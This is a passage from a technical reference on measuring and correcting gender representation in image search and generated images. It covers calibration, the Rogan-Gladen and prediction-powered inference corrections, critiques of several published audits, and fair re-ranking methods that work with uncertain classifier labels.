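Scores that are calibrated over all images can be wrong for every query. Suppose a score bin contains 40 results for "nurse", of which 36 show women, and 40 for "plumber", of which four do. The bin's probability of 50% is right on average, but the correct probability is 90% for the nurse results and 10% for the plumber results. The query is known for every image, so ignoring it discards useful information. Mehrotra and Celis's theory calls for the probability given everything known about an image, including its position in the results, but their bins use only the score.

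*Multicalibration* requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list:

P(people label the image "woman", given that its score is *p* and it belongs to group *g*) = *p*, for every *p* and every *g*

The groups can be queries, skin tones or combinations of the two, and they can overlap. Calibrating each of the 96 occupation queries separately with 20 bins would mean estimating 1,920 shares, with an average of only 2.3 images with a face for each share. Platt scaling with the same *a* for all queries and a separate *b* for each needs fewer estimates. It has the same form as the base-rate correction, which adds a constant to the log odds, except that the auditor learns the constant from labelled images.

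Even a small labelled sample for each query helps. If people label 50 results and find five women, the share of women is probably between 4% and 21%. An image with a 50% chance of showing a woman under the general calibration then gets a corrected chance of 6% to 27%. The range is wide, but all of it is much closer to the truth than 50%. For queries with fewer labels, the auditor can combine similar occupations.

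Correcting each group separately stops working when groups overlap, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out. A darker-skinned nurse belongs to one group for the search query and another for her skin tone, and the two corrections may give her different probabilities. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) describes the first multicalibration algorithm, which handles overlap by repeating its corrections. It looks for a group and a range of scores where the probabilities are off by more than a set tolerance, shifts them, and searches again, since the shift may have disturbed another group. It stops when it finds no gap above the tolerance.

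Multicalibration needs more labels than ordinary calibration. Halving the error of ordinary calibration takes about four times as many labels. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the error of multicalibration takes about eight times as many if the list of groups grows as the auditor aims for greater precision. With a fixed number of groups, such as 96 occupations, the factor stays at four, although 96 groups still need many more labels to begin with than one. The first multicalibration algorithm needed far more labels than the minimum. According to Hansen and colleagues, its known guarantee requires 16 times as many to halve the error.

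### When multicalibration is worth the labels

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, including the celebrity photo collection CelebA, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. They compared the results with ordinary training and ordinary calibration, and judged each method by its worst-calibrated group. Models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within groups. Multicalibration did not improve calibration in the worst group for simple neural networks on tabular data, such as income or credit records. It did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large image and language models. Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well, without the tuning that the multicalibration algorithms needed.

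Other comparisons are more favourable to the extra step. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found models that needed no repair, but reports that further processing generally reduced the error within groups. The choice of ordinary calibration method can matter too. In one test on US census data about laptop ownership in *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.406. Platt scaling also made the overall calibration about ten times worse, although it is meant to improve it. Either the method's two-parameter curve fitted those data very badly, or the program applied it in an unsuitable form. In both cases, the result is a good reason to draw a reliability diagram after calibrating as well as before.

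Hansen and colleagues' reassuring result probably does not carry over to occupation queries. They trained or fine-tuned their models on data from the same source as the test data, and a model can learn to be calibrated within a group only if its input contains some sign of the group. A ready-made face classifier receives a cropped face but not the query, so it cannot give an ambiguous face a higher probability of being a woman's among nurses than among plumbers. The failure in the running example is therefore expected.

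A weaker requirement, *multiaccuracy*, is easier to meet. The average probability in each group must match the share of women in that group, but the two need not match at every score. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, applied it to a gender classifier for faces, using a small labelled sample and no access to the classifier's internal workings. Their program first separates the images the classifier labelled female from those it labelled male. It then trains a simple model to predict the classifier's errors from image features, adjusts the probabilities wherever the model finds a pattern, and repeats this until no sizeable pattern is left. Accuracy improved for groups such as Black women, even though the program had no group labels and needed only features related to group membership.

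Kim and colleagues got better results with features from a separate network, trained without gender labels, than with features from inside the gender classifier. A classifier that confuses two kinds of face may not represent the difference between them, which could explain this. For search results, the auditor could add the query to the features. Multiaccuracy within each query would be enough for counting women, where only the average matters, but re-ranking picks out individual images, so the probabilities must be right at each score.

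All these methods need some correct labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tries to replace them with *weak labels*, which give only partial or indirect information about the right answer. In tests on artificial data, the error of its estimates shrank with the square root of the number of examples, as the theory predicted. For search results, a weak label could be a "he" or "she" in the caption beside an image. But the tests used weak labels whose relationship to the true ones was known. An auditor would still have to ask people to label a sample to find out how often captions agree with what viewers see, and whether they agree as often for plumbers as for nurses.

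## Estimating the share of women in search results

Women misclassified as men and men misclassified as women offset each other in the estimated share of women, but rarely exactly. The remaining error depends on the classifier's recall and on the true share of women, so the same classifier can overestimate the share for some queries and underestimate it for others.

### How errors change the total

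Let *t* be the true share of women, meaning the share that people would see. Let *a* be the classifier's recall for women and *b* its recall for men. The classifier labels a fraction *a* of the women and a fraction 1 − *b* of the men as women, so the measured share is

*m* = *a* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 results show women, a true share of 20%, and the classifier has a recall of 70% for women and 98% for men. It labels 140 of the women correctly and mislabels 16 of the 800 men as women, so the measured share is 15.6%. With a recall of 95% for women, it would label 190 of them correctly, and the measured share would be 20.6%.

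Recall can differ in this way between two search engines even if the auditor uses the same classifier for both. One engine may return mostly close-up portraits and the other mostly distant shots of people at work. The auditor would then report 20.6% women for the first and 15.6% for the second, although people would see 20% on both.

With the lower recall, the errors cancel only when 6.25% of the images show women. Above that share the count of women is too low, and below it the count is too high because there are so many men to mislabel. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) proves more generally that counting hard labels is rarely unbiased.

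Classifier errors also shrink measured differences in the share of women. When the true share rises by one percentage point, the measured share rises by only *a* + *b* − 1 points, or 0.68 in this example. If the true share rose from 20% to 30%, the measured share would rise from 15.6% to 22.4%, and an auditor would miss about a third of the change.

### Correcting with known error rates

If the auditor knows *a* and *b*, the equation can be solved for the true share:

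*t* = (*m* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In that field, recall for sick people is called sensitivity and recall for healthy people is called specificity. For the measured share of 15.6%, the correction gives (0.156 − 0.02) / 0.68, or 20%.

Dividing by 0.68 also enlarges the random error, and the recall figures add error of their own because they come from a sample. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

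[*m*(1 − *m*) / *n* + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *w* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*) / *k*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of images in the audit, and *w* and *k* are the numbers of women and men in the sample used to measure recall. With 1,000 images in the audit and 139 women and 139 men in the sample, the corrected share is 20%, give or take 4.8 percentage points. Adding more search results cannot bring this margin below 3.5 points, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the 278 images with human labels.

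The correction becomes unstable when *a* + *b* is close to 1. With a recall of 60% for women and 55% for men, the divisor is 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of nearly seven points in the corrected share. If the sum is exactly 1, the classifier labels women and men as "woman" at the same rate, and its labels contain no information about the share.

Even with a good test, a corrected estimate can be imprecise if the test's error rates were measured on a small sample. Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about −5% to 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

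The estimate can also be negative. This happens when the measured share of women is smaller than the share of men that the classifier mislabels, which is a real risk for queries such as "plumber". Auditors usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but that does not correct the interval around it. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million data sets and found that the traditional 95% intervals contained the true share much less than 95% of the time. A newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel worked, as did a Bayesian method that considers only shares between 0 and 1 and weighs each by how well it fits the data.

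All these methods assume that the classifier's recall is the same on the audited images as on the sample. If an auditor measured a recall of 95% for women on portraits and applied it to the distant figures in the example, the corrected share would be (0.156 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 14.6%, which is further from 20% than the uncorrected 15.6%.

*Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) describes the Rogan-Gladen correction and one other method as the most promising for such counts. The other method uses the share of women among the images with each hard label. In the table of 1,000 images near the start of this reference, people saw women in 84.2% of the images labelled "woman" and 12.9% of those labelled "man". Applying these shares to the 380 and 620 images gives the correct 40%. For the "CEO" results with 11% women, which the same classifier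 measured as 17.7%, the method gives 25.5%, which is too high because the shares depend on the base rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 11%, and is safer when the share of women in the labelled sample differs from that in the audited results.

### Summing probabilities

Counting hard labels ignores small probabilities that an image shows a woman, while adding up calibrated probabilities includes them. If 100 images each have a 12% chance of showing a woman, the first method gives an estimate of 0 women and the second gives 12. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls the first method "classify and count" and the second "probabilistic classify and count".

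The sum of the probabilities is right on average if the probabilities are right on average for that set of images. Overconfident raw scores don't meet this condition. For 100 images from the lowest bin of the earlier calibration table, they would add up to four women instead of 12. Probabilities calibrated on all occupations also fail to meet it when the share of women in the images differs from the share in the calibration data.

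### Adding a human-labelled sample

When the auditor can pay for human labels on a random sample of the audited results, there is a method that needs no assumption about the classifier's recall or calibration. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the classifier's error on the sample and subtract it from the total:

share of women = classifier's share in all images + (people's share in the sample − classifier's share in the sample)

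Suppose the classifier labels 15.6% of 10,000 images as women. People then label a random sample of 500 of these images and find 100 women, of whom the classifier missed 30. It also labelled eight men as women, so it counted 78 women in the sample. This is 22 fewer than people found, or 4.4% of the sample, so the corrected share is 15.6% + 4.4% = 20%.

The margin of error is 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the 500 human labels alone. Matching it with human labels alone would take nearly 1,000 images. The margin is smaller because the images on which people and the classifier agree add little uncertainty to the correction.

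Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on more than 1.3 million galaxy pictures that people had already labelled. To show that over 20% of the galaxies had spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. Treating the computer's labels as correct gave a narrow interval that did not contain the true share.

With a poor classifier, the original method can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, chosen from the data:

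share of women = people's share in the sample + λ × (classifier's share in all images − classifier's share in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the classifier is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.8.

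The table compares the methods on the same 10,000 images. For the last row, the auditor assigns each image a score equal to the share of women that human labellers found among the sample images with the same hard label.

| Method | Use of the 500 human labels | Expected result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count hard labels | None | 15.6% | 0.7 points |
| Count human labels only | The estimate itself | 20% | 3.5 points |
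| Rogan-Gladen correction | Measure recall | 20% | 3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Measure the error in the total | 20% | 2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | The same | 20% | 2.4 points |
| Sum calibrated probabilities | Calibrate | 20% | 2.4 points |

The hard labels give the wrong estimate with the smallest margin of error, because the usual margin accounts only for chance in the choice of images. The Rogan-Gladen correction improves little on the human labels here, but it lets the auditor reuse the recall figures for other results without new labels, as long as recall stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes this point about language models that grade other models' answers.

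For estimating an overall share, the best default is prediction-powered inference with a random sample labelled by people. The sample should include images of people whose faces the detector missed. The classifier has no label for these images, so they can all receive the same guess, such as 0.4. For a single query with 100 results, people can label every image.

### When the audit compares women with men

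Some audits measure more than the share of women, such as whether women get fewer of the top places. Hard labels can badly distort these comparisons. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses the problem for lenders, who often do not know applicants' race and guess it from where the applicants live.

In one example, a bank receives 100 applications from a rich neighbourhood and 100 from a poor one. Group A makes up 70 of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and the rest belong to group B. The bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. A program that assigns each applicant to the most likely group for their neighbourhood puts all the rich applicants in group A and all the poor ones in group B, so it reports a gap of 100 points.

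Suppose that an image search engine puts stock portraits at the top and photos of people at work further down, and that people see women in 70% of the portraits and 30% of the work photos. A classifier that relies mainly on picture style will label nearly all the portraits female and nearly all the work photos male. An audit that uses these labels will report that women get almost all the top places.

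Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights. Each approved applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B:

approval rate of a group = sum of (probability of belonging to the group × outcome) / sum of probabilities

where the outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. In the example this gives exactly 70% and 30%.

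The weighted formula is exact in large samples if, among people with the same information, the outcome does not depend on the group. The second example breaks this condition. In the rich neighbourhood, the bank now approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B. In the poor one, it approves 20% and 30% respectively. The true gap is 10 points in favour of group A, because more of its members live in the rich neighbourhood. Both methods overestimate this gap: hard labels give 46 points and the weighted formula about 18.

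The error can go the other way. Chen and colleagues estimated race from neighbourhood alone for about 17 million US mortgage applications where the applicant's race was known. Hard labels overstated the gap in approvals between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The weighted formula understated it because white applicants were mostly approved more often than their neighbours. Leaving out uncertain cases made the hard-label estimate worse. At a threshold of 0.9, 63% of the applicants had no label, and the rest came from the most segregated neighbourhoods.

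The weighted formula works for the top places in search results if women and men with similar pictures are equally likely to appear there. An audit should not assume this, because it is usually meant to find out whether it is true. It is safer to estimate the share of women separately for the top places and the rest, using a human-labelled sample from each. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) estimate group shares separately for each outcome in this way. They show that Chen and colleagues' two formulas are special cases of this approach, and that other methods of the same kind were more accurate in their tests.

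### Pew's audit of 2018

Pew Research Center's audit of occupation searches is a good test for the correction because the researchers published the classifier's error rates with their results.

The audit started with US government job titles and dropped those with fewer than 100,000 workers and those that people searched for less often than "childcare worker". This left 239 titles. The audit kept a title only if at least half of its Google image results showed only people doing the job, and 106 titles passed. The results for "physical therapist" mostly showed patients, and those for "preschool teacher" often included the children. One more title dropped out because it returned too few images. The audit therefore covers jobs that photographers tend to show without clients, which may not be typical of all jobs.

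Pew's researchers trained their own classifier on 26,981 faces, starting from a VGG-16 network like the one in the running example. The faces came from seven sources, including Brazilian politicians, Black and Asian celebrities, and searches such as "French man" for the 100 most populous countries. The classifier was right on 95% of the faces held back for testing and 88% of the faces from the search results. The 88% figure covers only the 924 of 996 faces on which three people agreed. Many of the faces it got wrong were blurry, small or partly hidden.

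The published figures give a recall of 90% for men and imply a recall of about 83% for women, so the divisor in the Rogan-Gladen correction is 0.73. The correction raises women's share of the people in the results only from 40% to 41%, because the errors nearly cancel at that share. Women held 46% of these jobs, so the finding that the images underrepresent women overall still holds.

Pew's second finding, that the images show more gender diversity than the jobs really have, is also doubtful. Pew reports that at least 80% of the workers were of one gender in 38% of the jobs, but that at least 80% of the people pictured were of one gender in only 21% of them. The classifier's errors alone would produce this pattern. Given its recall, it would measure results that showed only women as 83% women, and results that showed only men as 10% women. A job's results would have to be 96% women to measure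 as 80%.

The figures for single jobs have the same problem:

| Job | Women in the job | Women in the results, as measured | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 2% | 9% | Below zero |
| Machinist | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| Truck driver | 6% | 15% | 7% |
| Secretary | 95% | 74% | 88% |
| Bill collector | 71% | 20% | 13% |

Pew says the results for the first three jobs show a substantially higher share of women than the workforce has. Correction removes all or nearly all of this excess, but the large shortfall for bill collectors remains.

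The corrected figures for single jobs are rough, because they use the average recall for all jobs. For "chief executive", the correction turns 10% into almost zero, although people counted 11% women in the 2013 results for "CEO". Portraits of executives are probably clearer than the average picture, so the classifier mislabels fewer of the men. For "plumber", the correction makes Pew's 9% weak evidence that the results had more than 2% women, but it is too rough to show that they had none.

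Pew also found that the first woman appeared in position 3.7 on average and the first man in position 2.0. Most of this gap comes from the smaller number of women rather than their ranking, since the first woman will usually come later when there are fewer women, even in a random order. If each job's results were shuffled and each image showed one person, Pew's shares would put the first woman at about 3.3 and the first man at 2.0.

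### Real searches with human labels

Gleason and colleagues avoided classifier errors by having people label gender. They recorded real users' queries through a browser extension in 2020 and collected the Google and Bing results for them in August 2022. Software and then the researchers removed queries that returned few people, named a particular person or led to sexual images. This left 1,481 queries, and the researchers chose 220 from the 15 most common categories for labelling.

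A face detector selected images with visible faces from the top 15 results but did not label gender. At least two Mechanical Turk workers labelled each person as feminine presenting, masculine presenting, non-binary presenting or unsure. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.85, much higher than the 0.58 for the Occupations dataset. The two measures are not identical, but agreement was probably higher in part because every person had a visible face.

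Both search engines showed slightly more feminine than masculine people, but the difference could be due to chance. Sports had the lowest share of feminine people, with a 95% interval of 19% to 48%. The interval was 46% to 83% for fashion and 38% to 94% for tourism. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gleason and colleagues found no category whose share differed significantly from the share of women in the US population, 50.4%.

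These results do not contradict Pew's finding of 60% men, because the queries were different. They don't show that the categories are balanced either, because the intervals are wide. The width comes mainly from the small number of queries (only seven for tourism), so more labels for the same images would hardly narrow the intervals. A classifier could label the results for the other 1,261 queries, and the human labels could serve as the sample for prediction-powered inference. The researchers would have to weight that sample, because they chose up to 20 queries per category rather than a random selection.

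### An audit of generated images from September 2026

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer image generators are less biased than older ones. They made 8,000 images with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five prompt wordings, and another 100 with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the Stable Diffusion images male.

To check the labels, one of the researchers looked at 50 random images and agreed with DeepFace on 48 of them, or 96%. The 95% Wilson interval for 48 out of 50 runs from 87% to 99%, so DeepFace could be wrong on as many as 13% of the images. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could account for the male majority. One-sided errors are quite plausible for DeepFace, which mislabelled many women but hardly any men in earlier tests. But even if all the errors were women labelled male, subtracting 13 points would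 still leave a majority of 63% men.

The audit's more surprising result is that 57.6% of the images for ten traditionally female occupations, such as librarian and florist, showed men. This result does not hold once labelling errors are taken into account. About 90% of all the images that DeepFace labelled female were for these occupations, so most of the women it missed were probably there too. If the true error rate is the 4% seen in the check, and every error is a woman labelled male, DeepFace mislabelled 320 images, about 290 of them in these occupations. Correcting those labels lowers the share of men there from 57.6% to about 50%. At an error rate of 13%, the share would be about a third. Gupta and Brown's *p*-value for this result, about 3 in 10²², does not account for labelling errors.

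The comparison between versions is also fragile, because recall for women may differ between them. The share of images labelled male was 77.3% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On portraits, Doh and colleagues measured a recall for women of 51.1% for version 2.1 and 76.5% for 3.5 Medium, a close relative of 3 Medium. Correcting the shares with these values gives 56% men for the older version and 61% for the newer one, which reverses the order. These estimates are not reliable, because the portraits differ from pictures of people at work. But a check of 50 images has only about 12 per version, far too few to rule out such a difference in recall.

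Gupta and Brown report 68.5% men for GPT-image-1, which is impossible because 100 images with one label each must give a whole percentage. Their figures for the five occupations average 70%. They rightly treat this part as preliminary, since it uses 20 images per occupation.

Classifier errors are less likely to change the conclusions for the most extreme occupations. DeepFace labelled 97% to 100% of the programmers male in every version of Stable Diffusion. If it labelled half of the women male, a measured share of 3% women would mean a true share of about 6%, so the images would still be overwhelmingly of men. For social workers in version 2.1, the same correction would raise the share of women from 22% to 44%, still far below the 82% in the US workforce.

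*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) cites an earlier audit that counted how many occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures. A classifier can easily cause an error of that size, so a generator could pass or fail such a test because of labelling errors alone.

Gupta and Brown could settle the question about the female occupations by having people label 400 random images from those 4,000. Prediction-powered inference would then give the share of men to within about three points. With three answers per image, the labels would cost about $450 at the rate Gleason and colleagues paid.

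## Re-ranking search results with uncertain gender labels

Correcting a total does not help with re-ranking, which needs a label for each image. If a re-ranking program treats a classifier's labels as correct, the page of results can miss its target gender balance by a wide margin, and sometimes ends up less balanced than it would have been without re-ranking.

### How a fairness rule can backfire

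Suppose that 40% of the images in a large pool belong to a minority group and the rest to the majority, and that both groups' images are equally relevant. A page of the 100 most relevant images will have about 40 from the minority. Now suppose that a classifier labels the pool, and that 40% of its "minority" labels and 10% of its "majority" labels are wrong. A rule that requires 50 images with each label gives

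minority images = 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.1 = 35

The rule should have added ten minority images, but it removes a net five because the classifier labels too many images "minority" (60% of the pool). Without the rule, 60 of the 100 images on the page would have this label. The program therefore replaces ten of them with images labelled "majority". Six of the ten removed images really belong to the minority, but only one of the ten added images does.

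If *f* is the false discovery rate for the minority label, *g* the rate for the majority label and *n* the number of images on the page, then

minority images = (*n* / 2) × (1 − *f* + *g*)

The page's gender balance depends only on the difference between the two error rates. If 25% of the images under each label were mislabelled, the errors would cancel and the page would have 50 images from each group.

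Mehrotra and Celis observed the same effect in a test with artificial data. Their program chose 100 items from 500, with 40% minority items and roughly the error rates above. They measured balance by the *risk difference*, which for two groups and an equal target is

risk difference = 1 − |minority items − majority items| / items chosen

A risk difference of 1 is the fairest result; a 40–60 split has a risk difference of 0.80 and a 35–65 split has 0.70. Averaged over 500 runs, the risk difference was 0.81 without a rule, but it fell below 0.7 under the strictest rule for both methods that relied on hard labels. A gap of 30 percentage points between the two false discovery rates is a severe case, which Mehrotra and Celis justify by citing a similar gap in the 2018 *Gender Shades* results for one commercial classifier.

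If the classifier instead mislabels mostly women as men, the page shows too many women. At DeepFace's recall on the older computer-generated portraits, about 1% of the "woman" labels and 26% of the "man" labels would be wrong in a pool with 41.6% women. A page with 50 of each label would show about 62 women and 38 men. Its risk difference would be 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a page without the rule.

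Re-ranking also falls short when a query's results are very lopsided. In the earlier "CEO" example, with 11% women, about half of the classifier's "woman" labels were wrong, but only 3% of its "man" labels were. A page with equal numbers of each label would have about 26 women out of 100, which is more than 11 but only about half the target of 50.

### Chess players, founders and riders

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how inferred labels affect DetConstSort, a re-ranking program that LinkedIn developed and used for recruiters' searches. The program aims for proportional representation, so a group that makes up 20% of the whole list should hold at least two of the first ten places, four of the first 20, and so on.

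The researchers collected three ranked lists: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 founders of US startups by the funding they had raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes by rating. Each list included people's names, photos and self-identified gender. Mechanical Turk workers labelled race from the photos. The groups were combinations of race and gender, such as Asian women.

Ghosh and colleagues used five tools to infer labels. EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism predict race from a name, Genderize predicts gender from a name, and DeepFace predicts both from a face. They paired each name-based race tool with Genderize and used DeepFace alone, which gave four sets of labels. They compared the resulting rankings with the original list and with a re-ranking based on the correct labels.

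For the chess players, all four sets of inferred labels gave much less balanced rankings than the correct labels did. The ranking based on EthCNN and Genderize was even less fair than the original list, because these tools had labelled eight highly rated Asian men as women, who then filled places the program had reserved for women.

The equestrian rankings came close to the ranking based on correct labels, but most of the tools labelled Asian men as White men, so Asian men stayed under-represented. The list of founders was already fairly balanced. All five people whom the tools labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian, so they took the places meant for Hispanic men.

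In the chess test, the usual measure of ranking quality hardly changed whether or not the re-ranking made the list fairer, so an operator who watched only that measure would not notice when the re-ranking failed.

Ghosh and colleagues advise developers not to use inferred demographic data for fair ranking unless it is extremely accurate. They do not specify the accuracy required, which would depend on the groups. Much of the harm in their examples came from racial mislabelling in groups so small that a handful of errors mattered. Re-ranking images by gender involves two large groups, so a few errors do less harm. But when a query returns very few women, a few wrong labels matter, as they do in a list with very few Hispanic men.

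### Counting probabilities instead of labels

Hard labels fail most clearly when many images have a probability just above one half. Suppose a pool contains many images with a 51% chance of showing a man and many that certainly show women. Every uncertain image gets the hard label "man". A program that must select 50 of each will take 50 uncertain images and 50 images of women, so the page will show only 25 or 26 men on average. Mehrotra and Vishnoi use images at 51% to explain how a ranking can satisfy a rule according to its labels but still violate it.

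A re-ranking program can still miss its target if it draws each label at random according to its probability. Suppose a pool has 5,000 highly relevant images, each with a 2% chance of showing a woman. Random draws would label about 100 of them "woman". If the program filled half the page with these 100, the page would appear to meet the target, but only about two of them would show women, because the random label doesn't change each image's 2% chance.

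Mehrotra and Celis instead apply the rule to the *expected count*, which is the sum of the probabilities. An image with a 51% chance of showing a man counts as 0.51 of a man and 0.49 of a woman. In the first example, the program would have to choose 98 uncertain images and two certain women to reach an expected count of 50 men. In the backfire example, it would choose 80 items labelled "minority" and 20 labelled "majority":

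80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 50

The program has to find the most relevant page that meets this rule. Let *w* be an image's relevance, *q* its probability of showing a woman, and *x* 1 if the image is on the page and 0 if not. The program maximises the sum of *w* × *x* over all images, while keeping the sum of *x* equal to the page length and the sum of *q* × *x* within the limits set for women.

Finding the best page exactly is an NP-hard problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Mehrotra and Celis therefore let *x* take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the task into a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. Here is an invented example with six images, a page of four and a target of two expected women:

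| Image | Relevance | Chance of a woman | Relevance + 6.67 × chance | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 10.67 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 0.2 | 10.33 | 2/3 |
| C | 8 | 0.1 | 8.67 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 0.6 | 11.00 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 0.9 | 12.00 | 1 |
| F | 5 | 0.8 | 10.33 | 1/3 |

Without the rule, the page would show A, B, C and D, and the expected number of women would be one. The linear program replaces C with E and splits the last place between B and F. Solving the program amounts to giving each image a bonus proportional to its chance of showing a woman and then taking the highest totals, as the fourth column shows. The bonus of 6.67 is just large enough to bring the expected number to two.

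The last step turns fractions into whole images. With two groups, at most two images have a fractional *x*. The algorithm rounds both up, so this page would have five images: A, B, D, E and F. On a page of 100, one extra image hardly matters. In their experiments, Mehrotra and Celis instead used a random draw that keeps the page at its intended length. They got similar results with both methods.

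On the artificial data, the expected-count method raised the risk difference above 0.92. It could not have come much closer to 1, because even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the true number of minority items typically differs by chance from the expected 50 by about four. A difference of four items corresponds to a risk difference of about 0.93.

### Results on the Occupations images

For the image test, Mehrotra and Celis used only the 41 occupations with at least 80% women or at least 80% men. In each of 200 runs, the program randomly drew 500 images from these occupations and selected 100 of them. An image's relevance depended on its rank in the original Google results, and the first result was scored almost seven times as relevant as the hundredth.

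The target was an equal number of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical images, such as male and female plumbers. The table converts the average risk differences into the split they correspond to on a page of 100:

| Method | Risk difference | Stereotypical and other images |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.48 | 76 and 24 |
| Expected count, same probability for all images with the same hard label | 0.79 | about 60 and 40 |
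| Expected count, separate probability for each image | 0.86 | 57 and 43 |

With this classifier and these images, the two methods based on hard labels did no better than 0.79, but they still improved on the page without a rule. The expected-count method did better than both, even though some of its probabilities were badly wrong for the chosen occupations. It also kept more relevance at any given level of balance.

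The starting risk difference of 0.48 is a little higher than expected. If at least 80% of the images for every occupation were stereotypical, a random page should have a risk difference of 0.40 or less. Dropping the images without a detected face may have changed the mix, or Google's top results may have been less stereotypical than the rest.

A more important limitation is that each page mixed images from 41 occupations, whereas a real results page shows images for one query. The dataset averages 46 usable images for each of these occupations, perhaps nine of them counter-stereotypical. Even with perfect labels, a program could build a balanced page of only about 18 images for a typical query. A search engine would have to look well beyond its first 100 results to fill a longer page.

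### Keeping the balance at every position

A page with equal numbers of women and men can still put all the men at the top. To prevent this, Mehrotra and Vishnoi apply the rule to the first *k* results for every *k*. With an equal target, the expected numbers of women and men among the first ten results should each be about five. Their linear program has a variable for every pair of image and position, so choosing 25 results from 500 images takes 12,500 variables. If the solution places an image partly in one position and partly in another, the algorithm splits the solution into a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings, then merges these at random into a single ranking.

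The rule has to be looser near the top of the ranking because small groups of images vary more by chance. If each of the first two images has a 50% chance of showing a woman, both show the same gender half the time, and no algorithm can prevent this. The allowed excess therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / √*k* as *k* grows. The rule also needs some slack to protect relevance. Mehrotra and Vishnoi give an example in which a strict limit on the expected count rules out every useful ranking.

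The tests compared the gender split after every fifth result up to the 25th and gave more weight to imbalances near the top. This position-weighted risk difference is not directly comparable with the 2021 figures.

| Method | Artificial data | Occupations images |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.75 | not stated |
| Three methods using hard labels | at most 0.68 | at most 0.77 |
| 2021 method, results then sorted by relevance | 0.79 | at most 0.70 |
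| Expected count at every position | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The artificial data again had false discovery rates of 40% and 10%, and hard labels again made the results worse than using no rule. On the real images, the new method beat the best hard-label method by only 0.04. If the imbalance is spread evenly down the page, that difference narrows the gap between the two groups by about one image in 25. With only ten results, one of the hard-label methods did as well as the new method.

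The 2021 method probably did badly on the images because it balances the page as a whole and then sorts it by relevance, so stereotypical images can end up at the top.

The probabilities help more when the error rates of the two groups are further apart. In another artificial test, Mehrotra and Vishnoi varied the difference between the groups' false discovery rates. At 20 percentage points, their method's risk difference was 12% higher than that of two hard-label methods. At 10 points it was 4% higher, and at 5 points it was the same. This agrees with the backfire formula, in which a difference of 5 points moves only two or three images on a page of 100.

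They also randomly flipped some of the correct labels for the Occupations images. With at least 10% of the labels flipped, their method was more than 6.8% fairer than any other. With no labels flipped, it was 3.3% less fair than the hard-label methods, so using the labels directly is the better choice when they are very accurate.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi also ran their method on Ghosh and colleagues' chess list, with equal numbers from four groups as the target. Every re-ranking method improved on the original order, including those that used hard labels. Their method reached 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the hard-label methods. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, re-ranking with labels from EthCNN and Genderize had made the list less fair. Mehrotra and Vishnoi used Ethnicolr instead of EthCNN. The earlier study also aimed for proportional representation, divided the players into more racial groups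 and used a different ranking program. Whether inferred labels do harm may therefore depend on the target as well as on the labels.

### What the guarantees are worth on a real page

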